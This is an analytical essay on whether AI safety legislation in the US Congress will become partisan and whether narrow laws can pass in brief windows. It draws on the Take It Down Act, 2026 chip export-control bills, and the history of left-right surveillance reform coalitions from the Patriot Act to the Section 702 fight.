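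Neil O'Brian's research on abortion, guns and other cultural issues, which Grossmann (2025) presented in *How racial realignment ignited the culture war*, poses a harder problem for this view. O'Brian found that voters' racial attitudes correlated with their views on those issues well before the parties emphasized them. Once the parties had divided on race, they divided on the other issues too. Leaders may therefore be able to divide voters by party on an issue only when voters' other beliefs already push them in that direction. It is unclear which way those beliefs push on AI, since many voters distrust both big business and government. This is the best reason to think that AI could take longer to become partisan than climate change did, or might not become partisan at all.

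### What would confirm or refute the view

If AI safety is going to divide by party, we should see the gap between Republican and Democratic voters widen during the 2028 campaign and keep widening after the candidates move on to other subjects, as the gap on race did in the 1970s. We should see Republicans in Congress start to oppose safety bills from the new Democratic majority, even bills that resemble ones Republicans have sponsored. If a Democrat wins the presidency and endorses a safety law, Republican support for it should fall further. We should also see some of the progressive groups that fought AI companies under Trump turn to other causes, whether or not Congress has passed anything.

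The view would be in serious doubt if a president campaigned for a binding safety law and majorities of both parties still voted for it. It would also be wrong if party leaders took clearly opposing sides but their voters were still only a few points apart in the early 2030s, well beyond the four-year delay that Carmines and Stimson found. If the leaders never take opposing sides, the view will not really have been tested. One bipartisan vote would be little evidence either way, because many votes stay bipartisan even after a president takes a position.

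## The case for narrow laws passed in short windows

Some supporters of AI legislation don't expect the alliance behind it to last, and don't think it has to. They want to pass a law while left and right happen to agree, because the law can stay in force after the agreement ends. They advise keeping bills narrow enough for many members of Congress to accept, and having a draft ready when an election, a scandal or a deadline makes Congress want to act. The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, for example, passed when parts of the Patriot Act were expiring.

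### A window after the midterms

Early in 2026, Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, argued in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* that Congress would be deadlocked until the November midterms. Leicht expected a brief chance to legislate once the new Congress met, which presidential primaries would end around late 2027.

Leicht reasoned that Democrats had little to gain from a deal before the midterms. They could probably get the same law from the next Congress on better terms and with more of the credit, and meanwhile campaign against Republicans over AI. After the midterms that motive would weaken, and as public concern grew, few members would be content to have done nothing. Leicht thought Trump would probably sign whatever Congress agreed on, because a veto would hurt Vice President JD Vance's prospects in 2028. But primary candidates need to stand out from their party's front-runner,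 and a bipartisan compromise takes away an issue they want to run on. With small majorities, a few such candidates in Congress could block a bill.

The first part of Leicht's forecast was right. Congress passed no general AI law before the midterms, Senate talks on one stalled, and the Democrats who waited will now control both chambers. The window may close earlier than Leicht forecast, since the leading 2028 candidates had already taken opposing positions on AI by December 1, 2026, about a year before he expected the primaries to dominate. Trump also seems less likely to sign a law than Leicht assumed, because he has promised to become "Mr. Veto." The central prediction, that Congress will be ready to act in 2027, is still untested.

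### Why a law can outlast its supporters

Protecting a law takes fewer votes than passing one. Suppose 62 senators vote for an AI safety law and 20 of them, nearly a third, later turn against it. The remaining 42 can still filibuster a repeal bill, which would also have to pass the House and escape a veto.

Agencies and companies also adjust to new laws. An agency with a new duty hires staff and writes rules, and its next budget request starts from what it already spends. Once companies have built systems to comply, repeal saves them less money. Some companies adjust before a law passes. In late November 2026, while Congress was considering chip-tracking rules, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, said it would require foreign cloud companies that buy its chips to adopt software that can track the chips for US government audits.

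None of this protects a law with a sunset clause. Congress also usually funds agencies a year at a time, so opponents who can't repeal a testing program can still keep its funding too low for it to test much. An administration that dislikes a law can enforce it slowly or grant every exemption the text allows. A statute that leaves most decisions to officials is easier to pass because members of Congress don't have to settle the details, but it depends more on who wins the next presidential election.

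### The Take It Down Act

Congress has already passed one narrow law on AI harms with almost no opposition. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI. It also requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal rule, and platforms had a year to set up a request process.

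Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, sponsored the bill in the Senate, which passed it without a recorded vote because no senator objected. The House approved it 409–2. First Lady Melania Trump campaigned for it, and the president signed it in May 2025. Frances Lee's research on the Senate would suggest that Democrats had reason to resist a success for the Trump family, but hardly any did.

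The law's subject helps explain this. The victims were easy to identify, many were teenage girls, and few politicians wanted to defend the people who posted the images. The law also put its duties on those people and on the platforms that host images, so AI model developers had little reason to oppose it. Members of Congress disagree much more about AI in general than they did about this specific harm. When NOTUS classified 256 of them by their public statements and bills in 2026, nearly 70% of the Republicans were generally positive about AI and nearly 60% of the Democrats were generally critical. The categories were subjective, and some Democrats asked to be moved to a milder one, but the split was still far wider than in the 409–2 vote.

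The act has no expiration date, and the platforms have had to build their removal systems, so it should be hard to undo. It is too recent for us to know whether a later administration will enforce it with the same interest. It is also weak evidence of whether Congress would impose duties on the companies that build frontier models.

### Chip export controls in the defense bill

The export controls that senators are trying to pass in the annual defense bill are a harder case, because they would cost powerful companies money and the president's own policy has been inconsistent. The table summarizes the three main bills, as described in Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) and Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

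| Bill | Lead Senate sponsor | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Jim Banks (R-Indiana) | Bans sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and other adversaries for at least 18 months; gives Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Tom Cotton (R-Arkansas) | Requires location tracking or inventory monitoring of advanced chips sent abroad; exporters must report diversion or tampering |
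| MATCH Act | Pete Ricketts (R-Nebraska) | Restricts sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment; gives allied countries 150 days to adopt matching controls |

The ban would cover Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are a generation ahead of the H200 chips that the US government allows into China case by case. For less advanced chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify, among other things, that exports would not reduce supply in the United States, according to *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office.

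Supporters of the controls disagree about whether they are carrying out Trump's policy or correcting it. Banks presents his bill as reinforcing the president's restrictions. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, introduced the MATCH Act with Ricketts and accuses Trump of having "negotiated away our export controls" to China. Elizabeth Warren, a progressive Democrat, backs all three bills. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Banks, Warren Introduce AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), she warned that China would copy American technology and put American companies out of business, while Cotton wanted to keep the technology from a military adversary. In March, a House committee voted 42–0 to approve a bill similar to Cotton's.

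The bills faced substantial opposition. Trade groups led by the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google, urged congressional leaders in September to keep Cotton's bill out of the defense package. The Dutch government objected to the MATCH Act on behalf of ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, and negotiators later softened the act's rules on servicing. Banks's bill also changed. His May summary described a ban on the most capable chips without mentioning a time limit, and his July summary limited the ban to 18 months.

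Attaching the bills to the defense bill spared their sponsors three separate fights for Senate floor time but also tied them to unrelated disputes. The Senate passed its defense bill 77–20 in October 2025, according to Ripon Advance's *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (2025). In July 2026 the next one got only 50 of the 60 votes it needed to advance, because Democrats objected to the war in Iran. The House passed its version 216–212 under a rule that linked it to a disputed voter ID measure, as Lee (2026) reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. The chip measures had bipartisan support but had to wait until after the election.

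A scandal then increased the pressure to act. In November, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, came under scrutiny over an affair with a former executive of a Singapore-based customer. US authorities suspect her of spying for China, though Huang says he does not believe she is a Chinese agent. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on November 12 that consensus on limiting chip exports was growing (The Korea Times, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026). On December 3, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the bills for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Huang testified before Scott's committee the same day and acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

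Faisal reported that Scott's approval was the last the sponsors needed, since House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the bills. But the measures were not yet law, and on December 5 Banks was still urging the Senate to pass them, according to Prokerala's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). He had reason for caution. The Senate passed an earlier chip bill of his, the GAIN AI Act, in 2025, and Nvidia then lobbied with White House support to have it removed from the final defense package.

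This record supports the third view's emphasis on preparation, even if advocates can't predict when an opening will come. Republicans had agreed to put the bills in the defense package months before the scandal, so the scandal added momentum to bills that were already written. The record gives less support to Leicht's timing. He expected the opportunity in the new Congress, but it came in the lame-duck session, when efforts to renew Section 702 are also under way.

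The 18-month limit is a problem for anyone who wants the law to outlast the coalition. If the limit starts when the president signs the bill around the end of 2026, the ban on the most advanced chips will expire in mid-2028, during the presidential campaign. Its supporters would then have to rebuild their majority just when Leicht expects compromise to be hardest.

### What a narrow law leaves out

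Neither example would require an American company to test a frontier model, report a dangerous failure or stop a release. Export controls may slow the development of dangerous models in China, but members can support them without wanting safety duties for American companies. At the December hearing, Warren said she would fight to rein in AI development in the next Congress, then set that aside and appealed to people "no matter your view of AI regulation generally", according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Scott spoke of winning a race with China. The two can agree on chips because the bills do not address their larger disagreement.

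A narrow law could also reduce the public's demand for further action. Legislators who voted for it can tell voters that they have dealt with AI, and leaders may give the next bill less floor time. Leicht observed that a compromise tends to calm the debate, which is why he expected primary candidates to avoid one. That calm would hurt safety advocates if the compromise were weak. He worried that bargaining in 2027 could trade broad preemption of state laws for a few provisions on current harms, and that advocates might end up backing "AI laws that don't do much". Such a deal could leave the country with fewer safety rules than before.

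The Take It Down Act does not seem to have had this effect. The Senate rejected the ban on state AI laws about six weeks after Trump signed the act, and members of Congress have kept proposing safety bills. But it was a small law on one kind of abuse, so nobody could present it as Congress's answer to AI as a whole. A bill that had "AI safety" in its title but imposed few duties would be more likely to satisfy people who had not read it.

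Defenders of narrow laws reply that a first law builds the capacity for a second. An agency that collects incident reports learns which failures are common, and its staff can tell Congress what a stronger rule should cover. Chip policy has developed in roughly this way, even though the GAIN AI Act was defeated. Banks's office says the act's main ideas went into an administration rule on H200 exports in January 2026, and Banks designed the AI OVERWATCH Act to put that rule's controls into statute.

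The strength of this reply depends on which law passes first. Officials who enforce the removal of intimate images learn very little about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Tracking exported chips is somewhat more useful, since it would help officials find large concentrations of computing power abroad. Leicht suggested tying work on frontier models to issues that voters already care about. For instance, a child safety law could require companies to test chatbots for deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), instead of relying on age checks as other proposals do. Evaluators would gain skills they could use to test for more dangerous behavior. This is the strongest version of the narrow approach, but it makes the law less narrow, and companies that would accept an age check may fight a testing requirement.

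### How the view could turn out wrong

The argument is hard to test because almost any law can be called narrow after it passes, and almost any time when one passes can be called a window. Leicht's dates make this easier. If AI remains a major public concern through 2027 and Congress still passes nothing, the midterms will have mattered much less than he thought. His account of the primaries would also be wrong if Congress passed a demanding safety law in the middle of the 2028 campaign.

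The claim about durability would fail if Congress let the chip ban lapse as soon as Nvidia's troubles left the news, or if a new administration stopped enforcing the Take It Down Act and faced no political consequences. The argument about capacity will take longer to test. If Congress has passed several narrow AI laws by the early 2030s and officials still have no authority to examine a frontier model, the first laws will have taken the place of stronger ones.

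## Surveillance reform from the Patriot Act to the USA FREEDOM Act, 2001–2015

Most predictions about AI politics will take years to check, but surveillance reformers have already been through terrorist attacks, a change of president and several rounds of drafting. They set out to defend the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), which came from the political center. In 1975 a Senate committee chaired by Frank Church, an Idaho Democrat, found that the National Security Agency (NSA) had secretly obtained copies of millions of telegrams and that the FBI had spied on civil rights and antiwar groups. Congress responded with FISA, which required agencies to get an order from a special court before wiretapping people in the United States for foreign intelligence. The Senate passed it 95–1. Gerald Ford, a Republican, had backed an earlier version and Jimmy Carter, a Democrat, signed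 the final one, so the reform did not need the left and right wings to ally against their parties' leaders.

### The Patriot Act and its expiry dates

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, a left-right agreement on new police powers lasted nine days. On October 3 the House Judiciary Committee, which included some of the most liberal and most conservative members of the House, voted 36–0 for an antiterrorism bill with tighter limits than the Bush administration wanted. On October 12 House leaders replaced it with a bill closer to the administration's proposal. The final Patriot Act passed the House 357–66 and the Senate 98–1 later that month. The House members who voted no were 62 Democrats, three Republicans and Bernie Sanders, an independent. Bob Barr, a Georgia Republican who later led the campaign against parts of the law, voted for it.

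Critics did win one concession from Congress that mattered later, a sunset clause for sixteen of the surveillance provisions. A Department of Justice list shows them all expiring at the end of 2005.

### Patriots to Restore Checks and Balances

In March 2005, nine months before that deadline, the American Civil Liberties Union and a group of conservative organizations formed Patriots to Restore Checks and Balances, with Barr as chairman. The ACLU's list of members included the American Conservative Union, the Free Congress Foundation, Grover Norquist's Americans for Tax Reform, two gun-rights groups and an association of physicians. The law let agents collect records of gun purchases and medical treatment as well as library loans, so some members had their own interests at stake, but in public they all argued in terms of liberty.

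Each side also needed the other for protection. At the launch, which Fox News covered, the groups said a left-right alliance would make it harder for politicians to call critics of the law un-American, as had happened in 2001. Laura Murphy of the ACLU added that a Republican Congress and president would have to listen to conservatives. The coalition kept its demands small, telling President Bush that much of the Patriot Act had been necessary and objecting to three provisions. A Justice Department spokeswoman replied that there had been no verified violations of civil liberties under the law.

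The coalition had allies in Congress. That spring Sanders, the Republicans Jeff Flake and Ron Paul, and the Democrat Jerrold Nadler became chairs of a Patriot Act Reform Caucus, according to the American Booksellers Association's *Tri-Partisan Congressional Coalition Forms Patriot Act Caucus*. Reformers could already win votes in the House, which voted 309–118 in 2003 to cut off money for searches that agents disclose only afterward, and 238–187 in June 2005 to stop the FBI from using the act to get library and bookstore records. Both measures were amendments to spending bills, and neither became law.

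The expiry date gave the reformers more power than those majorities had given them. In December 2005 four Republican senators joined most Democrats in filibustering the renewal bill, on the day *The New York Times* revealed that the NSA had been wiretapping some Americans' international communications without warrants. Congress passed short extensions while the four Republicans negotiated with the White House. The senators settled for modest changes, and in March 2006 the Senate approved the renewal 89–10. The table shows what happened to the coalition's three targets.

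| Section | What it did | Due to expire in 2005? | Result in 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 213 | Let agents search a home or business and tell the owner later | No | Agents normally had to give notice within 30 days, though judges could allow longer |
| 215 | Let the FBI obtain business records, including library records, with a secret court order | Yes | The FBI had to give facts showing relevance to an investigation; recipients could challenge an order; new expiry date at the end of 2009 |
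| 802 | Defined domestic terrorism in terms that critics feared could cover political protest | No | The definition stayed, but prosecutors could no longer use it to seize property |

Of the three provisions, section 215 changed most, and it was the only one with an expiry date. The Congressional Research Service (2005) had noted proposals to make section 213 expire too, but Congress left it permanent. The renewal also let courts review national security letters, which the FBI uses to demand records without a judge's approval (Congressional Research Service, *USA PATRIOT Improvement and Reauthorization Act of 2005*). But Congress made fourteen of the sixteen expiring provisions permanent, so reformers lost most of their future leverage.

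Reformers had also misjudged the new text of section 215. In May 2006, two months after Bush signed the renewal, the government secretly persuaded the FISA court that the records of nearly all domestic phone calls could be "relevant" to terrorism investigations. Reformers had accepted that word as a limit, but it became the legal basis for bulk collection, and most of them did not learn of this for seven years.

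### A new president

Barack Obama had voted as a senator to sustain the 2005 filibuster, but as president he asked Congress to renew the expiring powers. In February 2010, a Democratic Congress extended them for a year without adding limits. A broader reform bill by Russ Feingold, the only senator to vote against the Patriot Act in 2001, never received a vote.

The alliance reappeared in February 2011, after Republicans had taken the House. Their leaders tried to pass another extension under suspension of the rules, which requires a two-thirds majority. The vote was 277 to 148, seven short, because 26 Republicans joined most Democrats against it. The reformers caused only a brief delay, as the leaders brought the extension back under ordinary rules within a week and it passed. In May Congress extended the powers until June 1, 2015.

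In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed the bulk collection of phone records. Polls soon showed that the parties' voters had switched positions on surveillance since the Bush years. The Pew Research Center's *Public Says Investigate Terrorism, Even If It Intrudes on Privacy* (2013) compared a survey taken that month with an ABC News/Washington Post poll from January 2006, after the earlier revelations about wiretapping. Gallup asked about phone records in both years and reported the results in *More Americans Disapprove Than Approve of Government Collecting Phone Records* (2006) and *Americans Disapprove of Government Surveillance Programs* (2013). The table gives the percentage who found the surveillance acceptable (Pew's comparison) or approved of it (Gallup's).

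| Poll | Republicans | Democrats | All adults | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew comparison, January 2006 | 75 | 37 | 51 | Republicans 38 points higher |
| Pew comparison, June 2013 | 52 | 64 | 56 | Democrats 12 points higher |
| Gallup, May 2006 | 72 | 20 | 43 | Republicans 52 points higher |
| Gallup, June 2013 | 32 | 49 | 37 | Democrats 17 points higher |

In Pew's comparison, acceptance fell by 23 points among Republicans and rose by 27 among Democrats, so the gap between them swung by 50 points while the national figure changed by only five. The swing is far too large to be sampling error. The 12-point gap in 2013 is less certain, because that survey's margin of error for comparing the two parties was about 10 points.

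In *Debunking the "partisan shifts" on surveillance*, Kennedy (2013) objected that the two polls had described different programs. Pollsters in 2006 asked about the NSA listening to phone calls and reading emails "without court approval", while in 2013 they asked about it getting secret court orders to track calls. A Democrat could reasonably reject the first program and accept the second, whoever was president.

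An experiment Pew ran in July 2013 helps measure how much the wording mattered. Pew described a surveillance program to about 2,000 people and varied the details. According to the Pew Research Center's *Government Surveillance* (2013), support was 12 points higher when the description mentioned court approval and 9 points higher when it mentioned fighting terrorism. The most favorable description got 25 points more support than the least favorable one. It mentioned both courts and terrorism and limited the program to records such as phone numbers and dates. Both earlier polls had mentioned terrorism. If the effects add up, the other two differences, court approval and the limit on records, would together account for about 16 points.

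That is more than half of the rise among Democrats, so Kennedy's objection is serious. But it can't explain why Republicans became less accepting of a program that sounded milder. In a 2013 experiment, Pew found that the wording affected both parties in similar ways, though this can't show how people would have reacted in 2006. Gallup's two questions are more alike, since neither mentioned courts, and they show an even larger swing. However, the 2013 question also covered internet communications.

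The change of president is the simplest explanation for why the parties moved in opposite directions, and Gallup gave the same explanation. The Week's *Americans only care about spying when the other party does it* (2013) passed on another possible explanation, that Republicans had seen surveillance as an emergency measure in 2006, when the September 11 attacks were more recent. But fading fear should have made Democrats less accepting of surveillance too.

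Voters still did not divide cleanly along party lines after the reversal. In another poll in July, 50% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats disapproved of the data collection, according to the Pew Research Center's *Few See Adequate Limits on NSA Surveillance Program* (2013). But 43% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats worried more that antiterrorism policy had gone too far in restricting civil liberties than that it had not gone far enough to protect the country. Among Republican voters who agreed with the Tea Party, that share had risen from 20% in October 2010 to 55%. Obama was president on both dates, so his election can't have been the only cause. Many Tea Party supporters suspected that officials would use the data against political opponents. Two months before the poll, the IRS had admitted that it had singled out Tea Party groups for scrutiny.

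### The Amash-Conyers amendment

The House voted on bulk collection on July 24, 2013, seven weeks after the first Snowden story. Justin Amash and John Conyers, a liberal Democrat, offered an amendment to the defense spending bill that would have stopped the NSA from using section 215 to collect the records of people not under investigation. Krayewski (2013) reported in *House Voting on Amash Amendment to Defund NSA Tomorrow* that Amash got the vote by threatening to bring some 20 Republicans with him to help defeat the procedural motion for the whole defense bill.

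Leaders of both parties then worked to defeat the amendment. Mother Jones' *Amash Amendment to Defund NSA Phone Program Fails in House* (2013) lists Obama, the top two House Republicans (John Boehner and Eric Cantor) and the top two House Democrats (Nancy Pelosi and Steny Hoyer) among the opponents. The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, lobbied members at the Capitol. In the debate, Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the Intelligence Committee, asked whether members had forgotten September 11.

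That day the House also voted 409–12 for a milder amendment by Mike Pompeo, a Kansas Republican. It barred the NSA from using section 702 to target Americans or section 215 to store the contents of their communications. Nadler told the House that existing law and policy already did this and that the amendment would not affect the collection of phone records, according to the Congressional Record (2013). He voted for it anyway. Members who opposed Amash's amendment could tell voters that they had supported limits on the NSA.

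The Amash-Conyers amendment failed 205–217. Democrats supported it 111–83 and Republicans opposed it 134–94. If seven members had switched from no to yes, it would have passed 212–210. Twelve members did not vote, but even if all of them had voted yes, the amendment would still have failed on a tie. At least three of them said afterward that they would have voted no, according to ProPublica's *Who Missed House Vote 412 (July 24, 2013)?*. Passage alone would not have ended the program, because the Senate and Obama would still have had to accept the spending bill, and its limits would have lasted only a year.

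House Democrats were much less willing than their voters to follow the president. About 57% of the Democrats who voted supported the Amash amendment, while only 36% of Democrats in Pew's poll that month disapproved of the data collection. House Republicans were less opposed to the data collection than their voters were, with 41% supporting the amendment and 50% of Republicans in the poll disapproving. Many Democrats had earlier votes to stay consistent with. Weigel (2013) found that most Democrats who had opposed renewing the Patriot Act in 2005 and were still in the House backed the amendment, though seven he named, including Pelosi, did not. He also counted 17 Republicans who had voted to renew the act under Bush but voted to restrict the NSA under Obama, including Jim Sensenbrenner, who had introduced the Patriot Act in the House.

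Those switches suggest that some Republicans were reacting to the president's party. They could also have been reacting to Snowden's revelations, and Sensenbrenner maintained that Congress had never meant to authorize bulk collection. The vote alone can't separate these motives.

The LegBranch analysis estimated how a member's chance of voting yes changed with ideology, distance from the political center, party, number of terms served, and whether the member had voted for the original Patriot Act. It measured ideology with a score that political scientists calculate from members' past votes, with liberals below zero and conservatives above it. Distance from the center was the same score without its sign, so a liberal at −0.6 and a conservative at +0.6 both counted as 0.6.

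Members farther from the ideological middle were more likely to vote yes, which is the ends-against-the-middle pattern. The number of terms a member had served made no difference, which counted against a popular theory that outsiders had rebelled against the establishment. Members' past votes did matter. Among the 135 who had also voted on the Patriot Act in 2001, 65% of its supporters voted against the Amash amendment, while 85% of its opponents voted for it.

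The method has several weaknesses besides leaving out first-term members, who had no earlier votes from which to calculate a score. Years in office are a poor measure of whether someone is an outsider. The Patriot Act variable was zero both for members who had opposed the law in 2001 and for those who had not been in Congress then. And because nearly every Democrat in the modern House is more liberal than nearly every Republican, a regression has trouble separating the effect of party from that of ideology, so the absence of a clear party effect does not mean that the parties voted alike. Daily Kos' *Know your caucuses* (2013) charted the same roll call and found support at both ends, but called the pattern "pretty weak".

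The vote was still unusual in a polarized House, and it put pressure on the agencies. Aftergood (2013), in *Fractured Consensus Seen in House Vote on Surveillance*, doubted that an intelligence program could last long with 49% of the House against it. Although Rogers had won, he promised to look for more privacy protections that fall.

### How the USA FREEDOM Act passed

Sensenbrenner and Patrick Leahy, a liberal Democratic senator from Vermont, introduced the USA FREEDOM Act in October 2013. It took 19 months to become law, and during that time the case for bulk collection weakened. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body, concluded that section 215 did not authorize the program. The board also found no instance involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism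 investigation. Two months later Obama proposed leaving the records with the phone companies and letting the NSA request the ones it needed.

After the president accepted the principle, the debate turned to the bill's wording. Before the House voted in May 2014, its leaders and the administration loosened the definition of a permitted search term. Many civil liberties groups and technology companies withdrew their support because they feared that agencies could still ask for all the records from a large area. The House passed this version 303–121. Leahy wrote a stricter version that the intelligence agencies agreed to, but in November it fell two votes short of the 60 it needed in the Senate. Republican opponents argued that it would weaken the country against the Islamic State, which had killed American hostages that summer. Rand Paul, a libertarian Republican from Kentucky, also voted no,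 because the bill would have extended parts of the Patriot Act.

The June 1, 2015 expiry date meant that defenders of surveillance needed Congress to pass a bill. Until then, the NSA could continue as before if Congress did nothing. After that date, the agencies would lose section 215 altogether, along with their powers to follow a suspect who changed phones and to monitor foreign suspects with no known link to a terrorist group.

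On May 7, 2015, a federal appeals court in New York made a simple extension of section 215 less useful to its supporters. It ruled in a case brought by the ACLU that the section had never authorized bulk collection. The judges did not decide whether the program was constitutional, and they left it running so that Congress could act. If Congress had renewed the section unchanged, the government would have faced more lawsuits over what it meant.

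Six days later the House passed a new version of the USA FREEDOM Act 338–88, with majorities of both parties in favor. The attorney general, the director of national intelligence and Boehner all supported it. Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate, wanted to extend the existing powers instead. On May 23 the Senate fell three votes short of advancing the House bill and then rejected McConnell's two-month extension, which got 45 votes. Paul refused to allow a shorter one. The powers lapsed at the end of May 31. On June 2 the Senate passed the House bill 67–32, and Obama signed it that night.

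The law ended the bulk collection of phone records after a six-month transition. The government now had to ask companies for records connected to a specific person, account or device. It could then obtain the records of the people that person had contacted, and of their contacts. The law also required the government to publish important FISA court opinions, in summary if necessary. It let the court's judges call on outside experts to argue for privacy.

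The agencies gave up a database that had been of little use to them and kept quick access to the records they considered useful. They also got the three expired powers back until December 2019. The reformers gave up much of the 2013 bill, which would have required a warrant to search communications collected under Section 702 for information about Americans and created a permanent advocate to oppose the government before the FISA court. The final law omitted the warrant requirement and replaced the permanent advocate with outside experts who could take part only when a judge invited them.

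These concessions split the coalition that had nearly won in 2013. Conyers, Nadler and Sensenbrenner sponsored the final bill. Amash voted against it because he thought it would authorize large-scale collection that a court had just found unlawful. In the Senate, Paul and Sanders voted no along with McConnell and about 28 other Republicans, most of whom thought the bill restricted surveillance too much. Party leaders, moderates and the more pragmatic reformers therefore enacted the law. The two wings had put the issue on the agenda and made a simple renewal impossible, but they did not write the final law together.

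It is hard to say which cause mattered most. Snowden's disclosures were almost certainly necessary, since few members of Congress had understood the program before then. But the disclosures and a nearly even House vote were not enough in 2013 or 2014, when the program would continue if Congress did nothing. The bill passed once the program was set to expire unless Congress acted and the agencies had decided they could accept the bill. This fits the view that Congress makes narrow laws in short windows. It also gives some support to the optimists, because reformers from both parties had spent two years preparing the bill that Congress took up when the window opened.

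### Warrantless searches and the Orlando attack

Reformers kept trying to win the warrant requirement they had dropped. Agencies could search the communications they had collected under Section 702 for an American's name or email address without a warrant. Three years in a row, Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, and Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, offered an amendment to the annual defense spending bill that would have denied agencies money for most such searches. It would also have barred the NSA and the CIA from pressing companies to build weaknesses into their products.

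| House vote | For | Against | Share in favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | 293 | 123 | 70% |
| June 2015 | 255 | 174 | 59% |
| June 2016 | 198 | 222 | 47% |

The 2014 amendment won far more votes than Amash's had, and most members of each party supported it. But spending bills must also pass the Senate, and negotiators left the amendment out of the final legislation in 2014 and again in 2015. Some members may have found it easy to vote for a limit they expected others to remove.

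On June 12, 2016, a gunman who had declared allegiance to the Islamic State killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando, Florida. Four days later, the House rejected the amendment by 24 votes. Opponents had argued that it would stop analysts from searching Section 702 data to see whether the killer, an American citizen, had been in contact with terrorists abroad.

The attack probably cost the reformers their majority, but it does not explain the whole decline. They had already lost 38 votes between 2014 and 2015. Republicans had gained seats in the midterms, and the 2015 vote came days after Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which some members may have considered enough. The reformers lost another 57 votes the following year, but members' opinions may have been changing before Orlando because of the terrorist attacks in Paris and San Bernardino in late 2015. Even so, the shooting changed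 the outcome if it led as few as 13 members to vote no.

The coalition survived the defeat. Massie and Lofgren still had 198 votes, nearly as many as Amash had in 2013, and reformers kept forcing votes on warrantless searches from 2018 onward.

### How the coalition did on the three tests

The coalition's clearest success was surviving a change of president. Its members opposed surveillance powers under both Bush and Obama, even though the parties' voters switched sides. In 2013, most House Democrats voted to restrict a program that Obama was defending. The case for partisan sorting predicts the voters' behavior well but the House Democrats' behavior poorly. Activists and members with long records on civil liberties seem to have held the alliance together, and new Republican recruits roughly offset the Democrats who sided with Obama. A coalition with fewer committed members might not have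 survived the same reversal.

The alliance could not pass new limits on surveillance during a crisis or just after an attack. In 2001 the Judiciary Committee's agreement collapsed almost at once. Fear of the Islamic State helped block reform in the Senate in 2014, and a House majority for a warrant requirement disappeared after the Orlando shooting. The alliance survived each defeat, but it got its best results in quieter periods, when members could oppose the agencies without being blamed for the latest deaths.

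The coalition's record on drafting is mixed. It could agree on a short amendment to defund one program, such as Amash-Conyers, but it divided over whether partial reform was better than none when it had to write a full statute that the Senate and the president would accept. Some of its members did help pass a law that ended the bulk program. They needed section 215's expiry date to do it, and that date existed only because Congress had put a time limit on the section in 2001 and kept renewing it for a few years at a time.

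## The fight over warrantless surveillance under Section 702, 2018–2026

After losing the 2016 vote on warrantless searches, reformers spent the next ten years trying to write a warrant requirement into Section 702 itself. The law's sunset clause gave them another chance at each renewal. In 2024 they fell one vote short in the House, and in June 2026 the authority lapsed for the first time since Congress created it in 2008. But Congress has not passed the warrant requirement, so Section 702 is a good test of whether a coalition that can block a law can also enact one.

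### The warrant proposal

Under Section 702, agencies made American phone and internet companies hand over the communications of foreign targets. They had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The FISA court approved the general procedures once a year but did not review each target. The main dispute is over whether the FBI should be able to search the stored messages for Americans' communications without a warrant.

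Reformers call these "backdoor searches" because the government would need a court order to monitor the same Americans directly. They want officials to get an order before reading the messages. The order could be a criminal warrant, which requires probable cause to expect evidence of a crime, or a FISA order, which requires probable cause that the person is working for a foreign power.

Three bills in 2026 would have renewed Section 702 with this requirement. Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, sponsored one with Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, and another with Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat. Andy Biggs, an Arizona Republican, introduced the third in the House. All three made exceptions for emergencies, for people who consent and for some cybersecurity searches, according to EPIC's *45-day Extension of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act* (2026), a letter to congressional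 leaders from nearly 80 civil society groups. The bills would also have restricted agencies' purchases of Americans' data from commercial brokers. The letter listed earlier improper searches for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, for journalists and members of Congress, and for protesters on the left and the right.

### The case for leaving the program alone

Defenders of Section 702 say it prevents attacks and that a warrant requirement would make it less useful. The Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026) credits the program with helping to stop a planned attack on a Taylor Swift concert in Austria in 2024 and contributing to the operation against al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri. It also cites official figures showing that Section 702 contributed to 63% of the articles in the president's daily intelligence brief in 2025. In April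 2026, former intelligence chiefs who had served presidents of both parties wrote that the country could not safely go without the program "even for a day", quoted in Nextgov's *Former national security officials urge Congress to renew Section 702 before expiration* (2026).

Their legal argument is that the government has already collected the messages lawfully, so an agent should not need further permission to look at them. They also argue, on practical grounds, that an agent who sees a foreign hacker contacting someone in the United States may not know whether that person is an accomplice or a victim, and so may be unable to show probable cause when a quick search would be most useful.

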